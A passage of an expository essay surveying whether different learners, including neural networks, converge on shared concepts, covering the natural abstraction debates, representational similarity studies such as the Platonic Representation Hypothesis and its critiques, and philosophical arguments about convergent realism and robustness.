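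*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* compares the looser standard with a measure of how much information a clerk must fetch from the notebooks. It splits the excess information into two parts. One comes from dependence between latents that the hierarchy doesn't explain, and the other from information in the notebooks that the answer doesn't reveal. If the excess is small, the latents must meet the looser standard's conditions on recovery and independence, but they can meet those conditions even when the excess is large. For example, a clerk who answers a question about one coin flip has to fetch the notebook about the coin's bias, most of which is irrelevant to that flip. Some useful latents therefore count as almost perfect even though answering small questions with them means fetching a lot of irrelevant information.

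### Senses, goals and instruments

All these results begin with shared observables, which learners with different senses may not have. In 2024 Martín Soto raised this problem with Wentworth in a published conversation. He began with goals, suggesting that pressure usefully summarises a gas only for someone who cares about its large-scale behaviour. Someone who wanted to know the position of one molecule would need a different summary.

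Wentworth replied that such a person could do no better. In the jar of nitrogen, a molecule collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies a small error in the estimate of its direction by a hundred or more. Unless someone has measured the molecules with extraordinary precision, pressure, volume and temperature soon predict the molecule's position as well as all the measurements together. Soto objected that pressure does not help predict the position at all. Both are right, because if nobody can predict the position, no summary helps and discarding the details makes the prediction no worse.

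This answer depends on what the observer can measure. Wentworth argued that people don't really choose which macrostates to track, because their observations determine which ones they can distinguish. They can choose only what else to discard. Soto concluded that an observer with different senses would start with different distinctions and might end up with different summaries, and Wentworth agreed. For example, pressure and temperature would not be enough for Maxwell's demon, which sorts single molecules.

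Wentworth didn't think the differences would last. He compared some goals to a game in which the players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, they do best to gather information and resources that would help under many possible rules. A learner with such a goal has a reason to acquire many concepts and to be able to learn new ones quickly. Soto added that such learners also build instruments. People can't see infrared light, but thermal cameras let them think about patterns of heat almost as easily as if they could.

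This makes it plausible that capable learners can understand one another's concepts, but a learner that can pick up a concept when needed may not already use it. Even pluralists expect learners to understand one another's categories. Soto also expected a learner's history to leave some differences, and wanted quantitative arguments that they would be small. He considered defining a natural abstraction as one that is a good summary for most observers on average. Like Franklin-Hall's range of inquirers, this definition would require someone to decide which observers to include.

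### The same board with different goals

Alfred Harwood argued later in 2024 that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the learners are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it studies the world. Defenders of the hypothesis can make an exception for its limited senses, but they can make similar exceptions for learners with different surroundings, amounts of memory or goals. Harwood worried that with enough of these exceptions, the hypothesis would amount to the claim that identical systems use identical concepts.

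To isolate the effect of goals, he imagined two systems that play on a six-by-six board. Each can see the whole board and turn any square black or white, but has too little memory to store a separate instruction for every square. The first scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The second scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The first should learn to distinguish top from bottom, and the second rim from middle. Half the rim squares and half the middle squares are in the top half, so neither distinction gives any information about the other.

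This is a good counterexample to the claim that learners in the same environment will always use the same concepts. It doesn't conflict with the theorems, because the board starts with a random pattern whose squares are independent. The squares share nothing that could be an interesting natural latent, so the only useful groupings come from the goals.

One reply to Harwood was to put both systems on the same board. Each would then need both distinctions to predict what the other will do. The finished boards also have a natural latent. If an observer finds a finished board and knows that one of the two systems played on it alone, she can tell which one from either half. The players' goals have become part of the world she is trying to predict.

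Harwood had a similar exchange with his critics about honeybees, which dance to show other bees where to find food. People can understand these dances although their senses and needs are very different from those of bees. Harwood answered that this took years of study by people who set out to understand bees, so it is hardly an example of learners converging by default. But the critics can point out that some of what the bees communicate was already familiar, since people had a concept of distance before they studied bees, even if the metre is a human convention.

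Concepts about the learner itself may be harder to translate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI systems to think very differently from people, has said he wouldn't be surprised if one had thoughts about electrons. He expects much larger differences in a concept such as "easy to understand", because it depends on who is trying to understand. In the theorems' terms, electrons affect many observables that both learners share, while one learner's effort may affect none of them.

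Defenders of the hypothesis also replied that learners can do without natural abstractions but would then need much more computation or data. A narrow system may use only a few of them, and a more general one should be able to use nearly all. On this view, the natural abstractions form a discrete set. Harwood can therefore test the hypothesis without requiring every learner to have the same concepts. If small changes in learners' goals or senses usually shifted their concepts by small amounts, and no particular concepts were favored, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. If learners instead kept choosing from the same limited list, their differences would be much less of a problem for it.

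## Do trained AI models arrive at the same representation?

Researchers can more easily check whether artificial neural networks form the same concepts than whether people and bees do. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input, and researchers can read the whole list. They can compare representations across networks that differ in design, training data or type of input.

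### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and larger and better networks supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

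Their main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models had learned by labelling pictures, others by filling in missing patches, and the CLIP models by matching pictures with text.

Two models' numbers can't be compared directly, because the lists have different lengths and the seventh number in one has no special connection with the seventh in the other. Huh and colleagues instead found each item's k nearest neighbours in each model. Their score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of those k neighbours that the two models have in common. With five items and k = 1, the results might look like this:

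| Item | Nearest by picture | Nearest by caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | dog | yes |
| dog | cat | cat | yes |
| lemon | tennis ball | orange | no |
| orange | tennis ball | lemon | no |
| tennis ball | lemon | dog | no |

The score is 2/5, or 0.4. Choosing neighbours at random would give an average score of k/(n − 1) for n items, which is 0.25 here. With k = 4, any two models would score 1, because each item has only four possible neighbours.

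Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so with 1,024 items the chance level was just under 0.01. Scores between language models and vision models tended to be higher when either model was better. The highest score was about 0.16, which is about sixteen times the chance level but means that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

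Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The more of 19 other visual tasks the models did well on, the more similar their representations were. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models can get closer to the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

They prove a version of their hypothesis for an idealised world, which consists of a series of events that each sense records without losing anything. Certain learners that practise telling which observations occur close together end up with these similarities:

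similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b within some time window. Each sense only relabels the same events, so learners with different senses end up with the same similarities. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The formula partly addresses this objection by specifying the similarities these learners would share.

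However, the formula depends on the length of the window. Breakfast and dinner rarely happen within the same minute but usually happen within the same day. A learner with a one-minute window and one with a one-day window would therefore end up with different similarities, even if they observed the same events. The proof gives a different endpoint for each window length.

### Similarity by chance

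Two networks can look similar even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies the networks' width and depth as two causes.

Width is the number of numbers, d, in each representation. It mainly affects global measures, which use the relations between all pairs of items. One popular global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), lists the similarities between all pairs of items in a table for each model, then compares the tables in much the same way as a correlation. A score of 1 means that the tables match perfectly, apart from an overall change of scale. Random points in a very wide space are all about equally far apart, so two tables of random similarities look alike. If both models' representations are independent random numbers, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d):

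| Width divided by number of items | CKA expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 |

The models in the Wikipedia experiment cover this range of widths. Real representations usually vary in fewer independent ways than random numbers do, so their chance levels are lower, but those levels still tend to rise with width. The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) whatever the width.

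The depth of two models can affect how similar their representations appear. Each layer has its own representation, and researchers don't know which layers correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 30, there are 720 comparisons. Deeper models have more chances to get a high score, just as the highest of ten dice averages about 5.8 while a single die averages 3.5.

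Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random one, and repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. They do this several hundred times and set a threshold that about 5 per cent of the shuffled searches exceed. The corrected score is:

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

They count it as zero if the original score is below the threshold. A perfect score remains 1.

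When they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore still agreed more about which items were neighbours. However, a version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no alignment after the correction, which means the models did not agree about how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues found a similar contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap for video and text, although small video models limited the overlap no matter how good the language model was.

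They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging only on shared local neighbourhoods. They named it after Aristotle because he wrote about relations between things. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but models can share neighbours without sharing distances.

### Does the correction remove too much?

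Correcting the highest score can mislead when chance levels differ between layers. Suppose two models' best real match is a pair of layers with a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, but another pair has a chance level of 0.4. The highest scores in the shuffled searches will keep coming from the second pair, so the threshold will be about 0.4 and the corrected score about 0.17. Using the first pair's chance level would give about 0.44.

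Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this could explain why the global trend disappeared. They measured how closely the highest CKA followed model size in four families of language models, where 1 means that it always rose with size and −1 means that it always fell:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
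| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the original score. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This conclusion seems fair, but the evidence is limited. The OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 families had only three sizes each, so a perfect trend in a given direction would occur by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues also tried correcting each pair of layers before choosing the highest score. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction, but it reversed to −0.88.

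A more serious problem for both hypotheses is that the trends, including the local one, can depend on how researchers prepare the numbers. Huh and colleagues limit unusually large values in a representation before comparing models, because a few extreme values can dominate the distances. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the average chance score, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with this limit, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it.

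### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, the measure links all the items into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total length that connects them. Single linkage uses the same links when it joins the closest groups first. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

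After Gröger et al.'s correction, tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models are converging on global structure as well as local neighbourhoods, but much less on distances.

To test distances, they gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely its two lengths match:

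weight = exp(−|log(length in first model / length in second model)| / τ)

They first rescaled the distances so that the models were comparable. The number τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link counts as 0.91 with τ = 1, as 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and as less than 0.0001 with τ = 0.01. These are the average corrected scores as a percentage of the scores without weights:

| τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
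|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test necessarily gives lower scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The rise in scores with model size also became weaker, which is more informative. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

Shi and colleagues object that tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, because the item is still on its own when single linkage reaches that link. These links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the vision and language models shared. At least 93 per cent of model pairs also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that this sharing grows with model size. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence that larger models are converging on global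 structure.

Models might rank all distances in the same order but scale them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified world, where two standard training objectives lead to the same order but one compresses the longer distances. In their simulations, no pair of learners agreed on the exact order of distances among eight items after 270 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion.

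Stretching that preserves the order of distances doesn't seem to explain the differences between real vision and language models. When Shi and colleagues allowed any such stretching, it typically explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight-line conversion did. The order of the distances therefore differs between models, as well as their sizes.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

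Whether ten neighbours count as local depends on the size of the collection. Ten is about 1 per cent of 1,024 pictures, so a car's nearest neighbours may include almost any vehicle. In a much larger collection, the car's nearest neighbour in a vision model might be another car at the same angle, while its nearest neighbour in a language model might be a caption about the same make of car. The two models' sets of neighbours would then overlap less, even though each set contains closer matches.

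Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Collection | Overlap for k = 1 | Overlap for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million items | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours, k, was always 1 per cent of the collection. Pairs of models with the same kind of input also kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. With a million items, the tendency for better language models to match vision models more closely disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1 per cent of the collection.

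Shi and colleagues found a similar decline. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the typical overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to the change of scale. A fixed k picks out smaller neighbourhoods in larger collections, much as a shorter ruler picks up smaller bends in a coastline.

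Koepke and colleagues accept that the scale changes, but conclude that vision and language models share only coarse structure. The two accounts are compatible and differ mostly over what should count as convergence. Koepke and colleagues have the better case against the original hypothesis, because if the models shared a single representation, their structure would have to match at fine scales too.

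Global measures can also be sensitive to different scales. CKA depends mostly on a few broad differences between items, such as whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), in the version that Koepke and colleagues use, compares the full ranking of distances between items. On photographs with long captions, the agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA.

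When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three broadest directions in which the items varied, RSA between vision and language models was 0.75. Adding the finer directions lowered it to 0.55, although models with the same kind of input remained similar in those directions. The same networks can therefore look similar at one scale and different at another, and choosing a similarity measure partly means choosing a scale. "Local" and "global" don't fully describe that choice, since neighbour overlap can be coarse in a small collection and CKA can be coarse even though it uses every pair of items.

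The overlap between language and vision models may also stop rising as language models become more able. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including newer and stronger ones. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' overlap with the DINOv2 vision models levelled off. The earlier trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting ordinary text. They kept the vision models fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

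### Which differences matter?

Vision and language models agree less than two vision models do, partly because images and captions provide different information. A caption may say that a dog is on a beach without mentioning its position or the colour of the sand. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions increased the overlap between language and vision models, but expected the information missing from captions to limit that overlap. Koepke and colleagues found that the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. Six language models ordered the items within each category almost identically, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The captions therefore contained plenty of fine detail, but the vision models organised it differently.

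A picture can have many captions, and a caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each picture, or more pictures for each caption, the overlap fell. Some of this decline comes from the measure, because a picture's nearest neighbour may now be another picture with the same caption. In a comparison using captioned sound recordings, better language models were no closer to the sound model, perhaps because the captions were short.

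Models with similar designs can look alike before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared designs and data, and is not evidence of convergence on reality. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about CKA, but it doesn't prove that conclusion. Even an untrained network can give similar representations to sentences that share many words, so its high score may partly reflect the sentences. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that a representation depends on the input data as well as on the model.

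Trained language models' representations may also match more closely on which words appear together than on what those words mean. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related concepts formed clear clusters in three of four models, but synonyms that don't look alike formed them in only one. This suggests that a model could place "doctor" near "hospital" without placing it as near to "physician".

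The training method can affect whether models arrive at the same representation, regardless of how much data they have. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Such a network can stretch its compressed representation in some direction and undo the change during reconstruction, so many representations work equally well. Without a rule for choosing between them, none of 48 pairs of training runs reached a CKA similarity score of 0.99 at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, the representations reliably agreed when there was enough data.

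These networks can differ in how far apart they place the same inputs. Even so, with enough data, a simple linear conversion turns one network's representation into another's. CKA gives a lower similarity score if that conversion stretches some directions more than others.

Researchers can test translation more directly by stitching models together. They train a simple conversion that connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then check whether the combined network works. In a 2015 study cited by Huh and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Jack Merullo and colleagues later connected a vision model to a language model with one linear conversion and obtained good picture captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* applies stitching and neighbour overlap to world models,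 which predict how actions change their surroundings. Successful stitching is closer than neighbour overlap to the kind of translation that theorems about natural latents guarantee, but it shows only that the first model has kept the information the second needs.

### Molecules, galaxies and brains

People take most photographs and write most captions, so models might agree because they learn from human choices. Models of molecules and galaxies provide a partial check. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some used chemical formulas written as text, and others used the positions of atoms. Better models of the forces between atoms had more similar representations. But for structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models produced similar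 representations that contained little information.

Agreement can therefore be a sign of shared failure. *Convergence Without Understanding* found a similar pattern in language models, whose representations agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A high similarity score is better evidence that two models have found the same useful structure if both can also make good predictions from their representations.

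*The Platonic Universe* (2025), by the UniverseTBD collaboration, compared models of telescope images and spectra and found that neighbour overlap generally rose with model size. Nobody designed galaxies to be easy for people to classify, but astronomers did choose which wavelengths and objects to record.

Huh and colleagues review evidence that brain activity resembles the representations in neural networks. They suggest that brains and networks both have to extract structure from the same sort of data for similar tasks. Colin Conwell and colleagues found in 2022 that training data has a large effect on this resemblance, while Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth have argued that a representation's general usefulness matters more than any particular task. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* uses the hypothesis to predict that, if brains share the ideal representation, whatever brings models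 closer to it should also make them more like brains.

Testing this prediction raises the same measurement problems. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of similarity measure can change which models seem most brain-like, and that flexible methods can inflate scores when representations are very wide. Human brains are also a limited test of the hypothesis, because the pictures and text used to train models come from people with similar brains.

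### Classifiers that use several resolutions

Ordinary image classifiers can mistake one thing for another after changes that people barely notice. If human categories stay recognisable as a picture becomes blurrier or sharper, requiring a network to be consistent across resolutions might make its categories more human. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried this in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) by giving their classifier several noisy versions of each picture at different resolutions and combining predictions from several of its layers.

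The resulting classifier seemed much harder to fool. When researchers searched for changes that would make it label an image as a different object, the changes often looked like that object to people too. This suggested that the classifier's categories had become closer to human ones.

Later the same year, Jie Zhang and colleagues tested the method with attacks designed for it. Accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on a set of pictures with ten categories, and from 48 to 14 per cent on a set with a hundred. They found that the added noise and the way the classifier combined its predictions had made it hard to work out which changes to try in earlier attacks. The mistakes found by a standard search could look more human, but small changes that would not mislead a person could still fool the classifier most of the time.

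## What would agreement among learners show about the world?

Nobody can compare a set of categories directly with an uncategorised world to see whether they match. Page, in *Carving Nature at its Inherent Joints*, examines attempts to get round this by finding an independent sign that a classification follows real divisions. Agreement between different learners looks like a good candidate, and the argument from it is short:

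1. Learners that differ from one another come to use the same categories.
2. The best explanation is that these categories match a structure that exists whatever any learner thinks.
3. So the shared categories are probably objective.

Experiments with neural networks only partly support the first step, since vision and language models share some coarse structure but much less fine detail. The second step has a longer history.

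### From Peirce to convergent realism

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to accept in the end, and the real as whatever that opinion represents. One of his examples was the speed of light, which one person might measure from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another with apparatus on the ground. Their first results may differ, but Peirce expected them to converge as both methods improved.

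Peirce did not treat present agreement as proof of truth. He allowed that people might all accept an arbitrary belief for as long as humanity lasted, and thought that a later species of investigators would still reach the true one. This follows almost automatically from his definition of truth as the opinion that investigators would ultimately agree on. But the definition applies only to agreement at the end of unlimited inquiry, which nobody can observe.

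In the 1970s, philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd defended convergent realism, the view that theories in mature sciences are approximately true and that later theories come closer to the truth while keeping what earlier ones got right. They thought this best explained why science succeeds. Huh and colleagues connect their Platonic hypothesis about neural networks to this view.

### Successful theories of things that don't exist

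In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) objected that many successful theories were about things that don't exist. In the early nineteenth century, physicists explained reflection, interference and polarisation as effects of waves in an ether that filled space. The theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, and experimenters then found it. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy, but physicists have since abandoned it.

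Laudan's list also includes phlogiston, the fluid theory of heat and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy. He adds that a theory whose terms refer to real things, which he describes as one that "cuts the world at its joints", can still do badly. Atoms exist, but eighteenth-century atomic theory was so unhelpful that most chemists gave it up.

The list is hard to use as a statistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* notes that there is no agreed way to count theories, and that the evidence for the four humours was nothing like the evidence for modern medicine. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos reply in more detail that only some parts of a theory produce its successes, and that later scientists kept those parts. For example, Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived the move from the ether to Maxwell's electromagnetic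 theory. Both theories predict that a surface of ordinary glass reflects about 4 per cent of the light that hits it head-on.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford suspects that this reply is circular. Realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it work, so the two sets of parts are bound to match. Psillos answers that we can look for the sources of an old theory's success without considering what replaced it. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, considers a method for identifying at least some of the working parts in advance, but adds new cases that cause trouble for realists.

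One such case is Arnold Sommerfeld's formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. He derived it in 1916 by assuming that electrons follow elliptical orbits. Paul Dirac's theory later gave the same formula for electrons that have spin and no such orbits. This fits Henri Poincaré's view that science gives us knowledge of relations between things and not of the things themselves. It gives less support to the view that shared categories are objective, because scientists can keep a relation after abandoning the categories they used to derive it.

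### Human photographs and human instruments

The physicists who believed in the ether also read the same journals and used similar equipment. Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in theoretical physics and its philosophy, made a similar point about AI models in 2026. She accepts that they are converging and says she would have expected it anyway. In her view, they are converging on a description of the world at human scale, for three reasons:

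- The training data mostly concern things of about our size, such as dogs and chairs.
- People took the photographs and wrote the text, and chose what was worth recording.
- Neural networks share learning biases, such as a preference for simple and smooth solutions.

A vision model learns about cars from pictures people took of them, and a language model learns about cars from what people wrote, so it would not be surprising if the two models organised cars in similar ways.

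Someone could respond by training a model on everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. Stakenborg replies that these data would still reflect human choices, because people designed the instruments using human theories and pointed them at what interested them. She also suspects that researchers overestimate agreement because they notice tidy features, such as neurons that respond to edges, and pay less attention to messy ones. An example of a messy feature is a neuron in a vision network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

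Her point about human choices is strongest when selection creates a pattern that doesn't exist in the world. Suppose half of all photographs of birds in a wood come out sharp, whether the bird is common or rare. A photographer deletes every blurred picture of a common bird and keeps the rest. In the remaining collection, all the pictures of common birds are sharp, but only half the pictures of rare birds are. Learners trained on this collection would all agree that common birds are more likely to come out sharp, which is true of the collection but not of the birds in the wood.

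But human choices don't usually work like this. They explain why there are so many pictures of cars, but not why a car that loses a wheel stops moving. In many cases, selection determines which real patterns appear in the models' data. Instruments are similar, in that theory guides where physicists look but doesn't determine what they find. Stakenborg points out that physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson. They found it, but more than a decade of searching turned up none of the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry.

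### Would other learners settle on other categories?

Stakenborg compares the shared human-scale description to a basin that learners roll into, and thinks other basins probably exist. A model trained only on quantum simulations might develop categories that can't be matched with everyday objects, and one trained on cosmology might organise everything around dark matter and large-scale structure.

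Such models would certainly have different concepts, but this alone wouldn't threaten realism. A model of galaxies with no concept of a dog doesn't contradict a model that has one. Ecologists and particle physicists already use different kinds, and both can be right. Two learners would threaten realism if they predicted the same observations equally well but used categories that couldn't be worked out from one another. Harwood's two board players have unrelated categories, although each could learn the other's. Stakenborg gives no trained pair of models that meets the stricter condition, so her claim about rival basins is still a reasonable conjecture.

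She also argues from physics that theories for different scales often don't fit together smoothly, so more data from more scales might produce a patchwork instead of one unified picture. Newton described gravity as a force that acts instantly across space, while Einstein described it as the curvature of spacetime. To show that Einstein's theory turns into Newton's when gravity is weak and speeds are low, mathematicians had to rewrite Newton's theory in a geometrical form that he never used.

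We may well always need a patchwork of theories rather than a single level of description, but different learners could still converge on the same patchwork. Human engineers use Newton's theory for bridges and Einstein's for the clocks on navigation satellites. Engineers on another planet might do the same, because the errors in Newton's theory would also be tiny for their bridges and significant for their satellite clocks.

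Some of Stakenborg's own examples help the realist's case. She mentions programs that recovered Newton's laws from records of moving objects, and AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. She accepts that specialised networks like these can find genuine physical structure that people did not know about. Although people chose the data, they did not decide what the networks would find in it.

### Sharks, dolphins and squid

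*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position between Stakenborg's and the natural abstraction hypothesis, modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct reptiles, have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. In the same way, learners in similar environments and under similar pressures should arrive at the same abstractions.

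Learners share more concepts when their circumstances are more alike. The post predicts that aliens anywhere in our universe would discover arithmetic, geometry, causes and approximate objects. If they lived at roughly the scale of a metre, a second and a kilogram, they would probably also have categories like liquids, containers and tools. They would need to study Earth, or learn from human data, to acquire the concepts of apples, money and promises.

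Objects come early in this list because they save so much memory. An exact description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few numbers for its position and motion are often enough to predict where it will go.

Convergence can also depend on an accident of history. The shark's shape requires a backbone, which evolved only once, and octopuses hunt in the same seas with very different bodies. The post's main example from AI, an image classifier that Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained at several resolutions, is weaker than it first seemed because later attacks fooled that classifier too.

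One commenter replied that every learner faces the same relevant pressures, because all of them need to predict well without using too much time or memory. The commenter thought the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting if it required learners to share more than this. The commenter also expected learners with different senses to share many abstractions.

The reply is right that computation always uses resources, but "predict well" is incomplete until we know what a learner has to predict. The naturalist with one bit of memory grouped the dolphin with the bat for one question and with the tuna for another. Learners also differ in how tightly memory limits them. A commenter on Stakenborg's essay reported training the same kind of network in the same way on two collections of text. When the collection was small enough to memorise, the network reached 97 per cent accuracy in training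 but learned nothing it could use elsewhere. When the collection was too large to memorise, accuracy was only about 43 per cent, but the network's concepts also worked on novels it had never seen. Nobody seems to have independently checked this informal report. If it is correct, the supposedly universal pressure to save memory affects only learners that are short of it.

The post treats convergence mainly as a fact about learning and doesn't assume that it is evidence about the world. Comparing sharks with dolphins suggests that these are harder to separate. Dolphins beat their tails up and down because of their ancestry on land, while sharks beat theirs from side to side. Both are streamlined, and fast squid have a similar shape even though they have no backbone. An observer who had never touched water could learn something about drag from that shared shape, but not from the direction in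 which a tail beats. Convergence that depends on circumstances can still be evidence about the world, and it is the best evidence for features that persist when the circumstances change.

### How much is agreement worth?

How strongly agreement supports realism depends on how likely the agreement would have been without objective structure. Suppose, using invented figures, that two similar AI models would agree with probability 0.9 if their categories followed objective structure, and with probability 0.8 if only their shared data and design were responsible. Two learners with different senses, sizes and purposes might agree with probability 0.7 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For someone who starts at 50 per cent, agreement between the similar models would raise the probability of objective structure to about 53 per cent, while agreement between the different learners would raise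 it to about 88 per cent.

| | Chance of agreement if structure is objective | Chance if only shared conditions matter | Ratio | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar learners | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% | 33% |
| Different learners | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% | 25% |

Agreement between similar learners is almost no evidence that the world itself is divided the way they divide it, because we would expect them to agree whether or not it is. Different learners are less likely to agree, but their agreement is much stronger evidence. Even then, someone who started out 10 per cent confident that the world is divided that way would become only 44 per cent confident.

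Testing more models of the same kind adds little evidence about the world. If nine models agree because they all learned from the internet, a tenth that also learned from it will probably agree for the same reason. Most comparisons available so far are between learners that are alike in some ways and different in others. In one study, Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues found related patterns in the responses of human and macaque brains to the same 92 pictures of objects. Macaques did not learn from human text, but they have eyes much like ours and live at nearly the same scale.

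Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls the stronger kind of agreement robustness. A result is robust when independent methods all give it, as in Ladyman's triangulation, and Wimsatt uses robustness as a criterion for what is real. For example, Jean Perrin compared about a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, from phenomena as different as the jiggling of grains in a liquid, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. They all fell between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. If atoms did not exist, there would be no reason for estimates from such different phenomena to agree.

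The value of agreement as evidence depends on whether the methods are independent. If three methods each give a false positive one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If their errors come from the same fault, all three will be wrong together one time in ten. Wimsatt calls agreement due to a shared fault pseudo-robustness, and accepts that any claim of robustness might turn out to be a case of it. Khalili has more recently proposed a stricter criterion, under which we may take a property to be real if it is the only thing we can infer from evidence obtained in a variety of independent ways.

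The biologist Richard Levins extended the idea from measurements to models, writing in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Each model simplifies the world in its own way, so whatever they all imply should not depend on any one simplification. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models may agree because of something they have in common. Two neural networks with different designs, for example, are different models in Levins's sense, but they will make the same mistake about birds if both learned from the photographer's collection.

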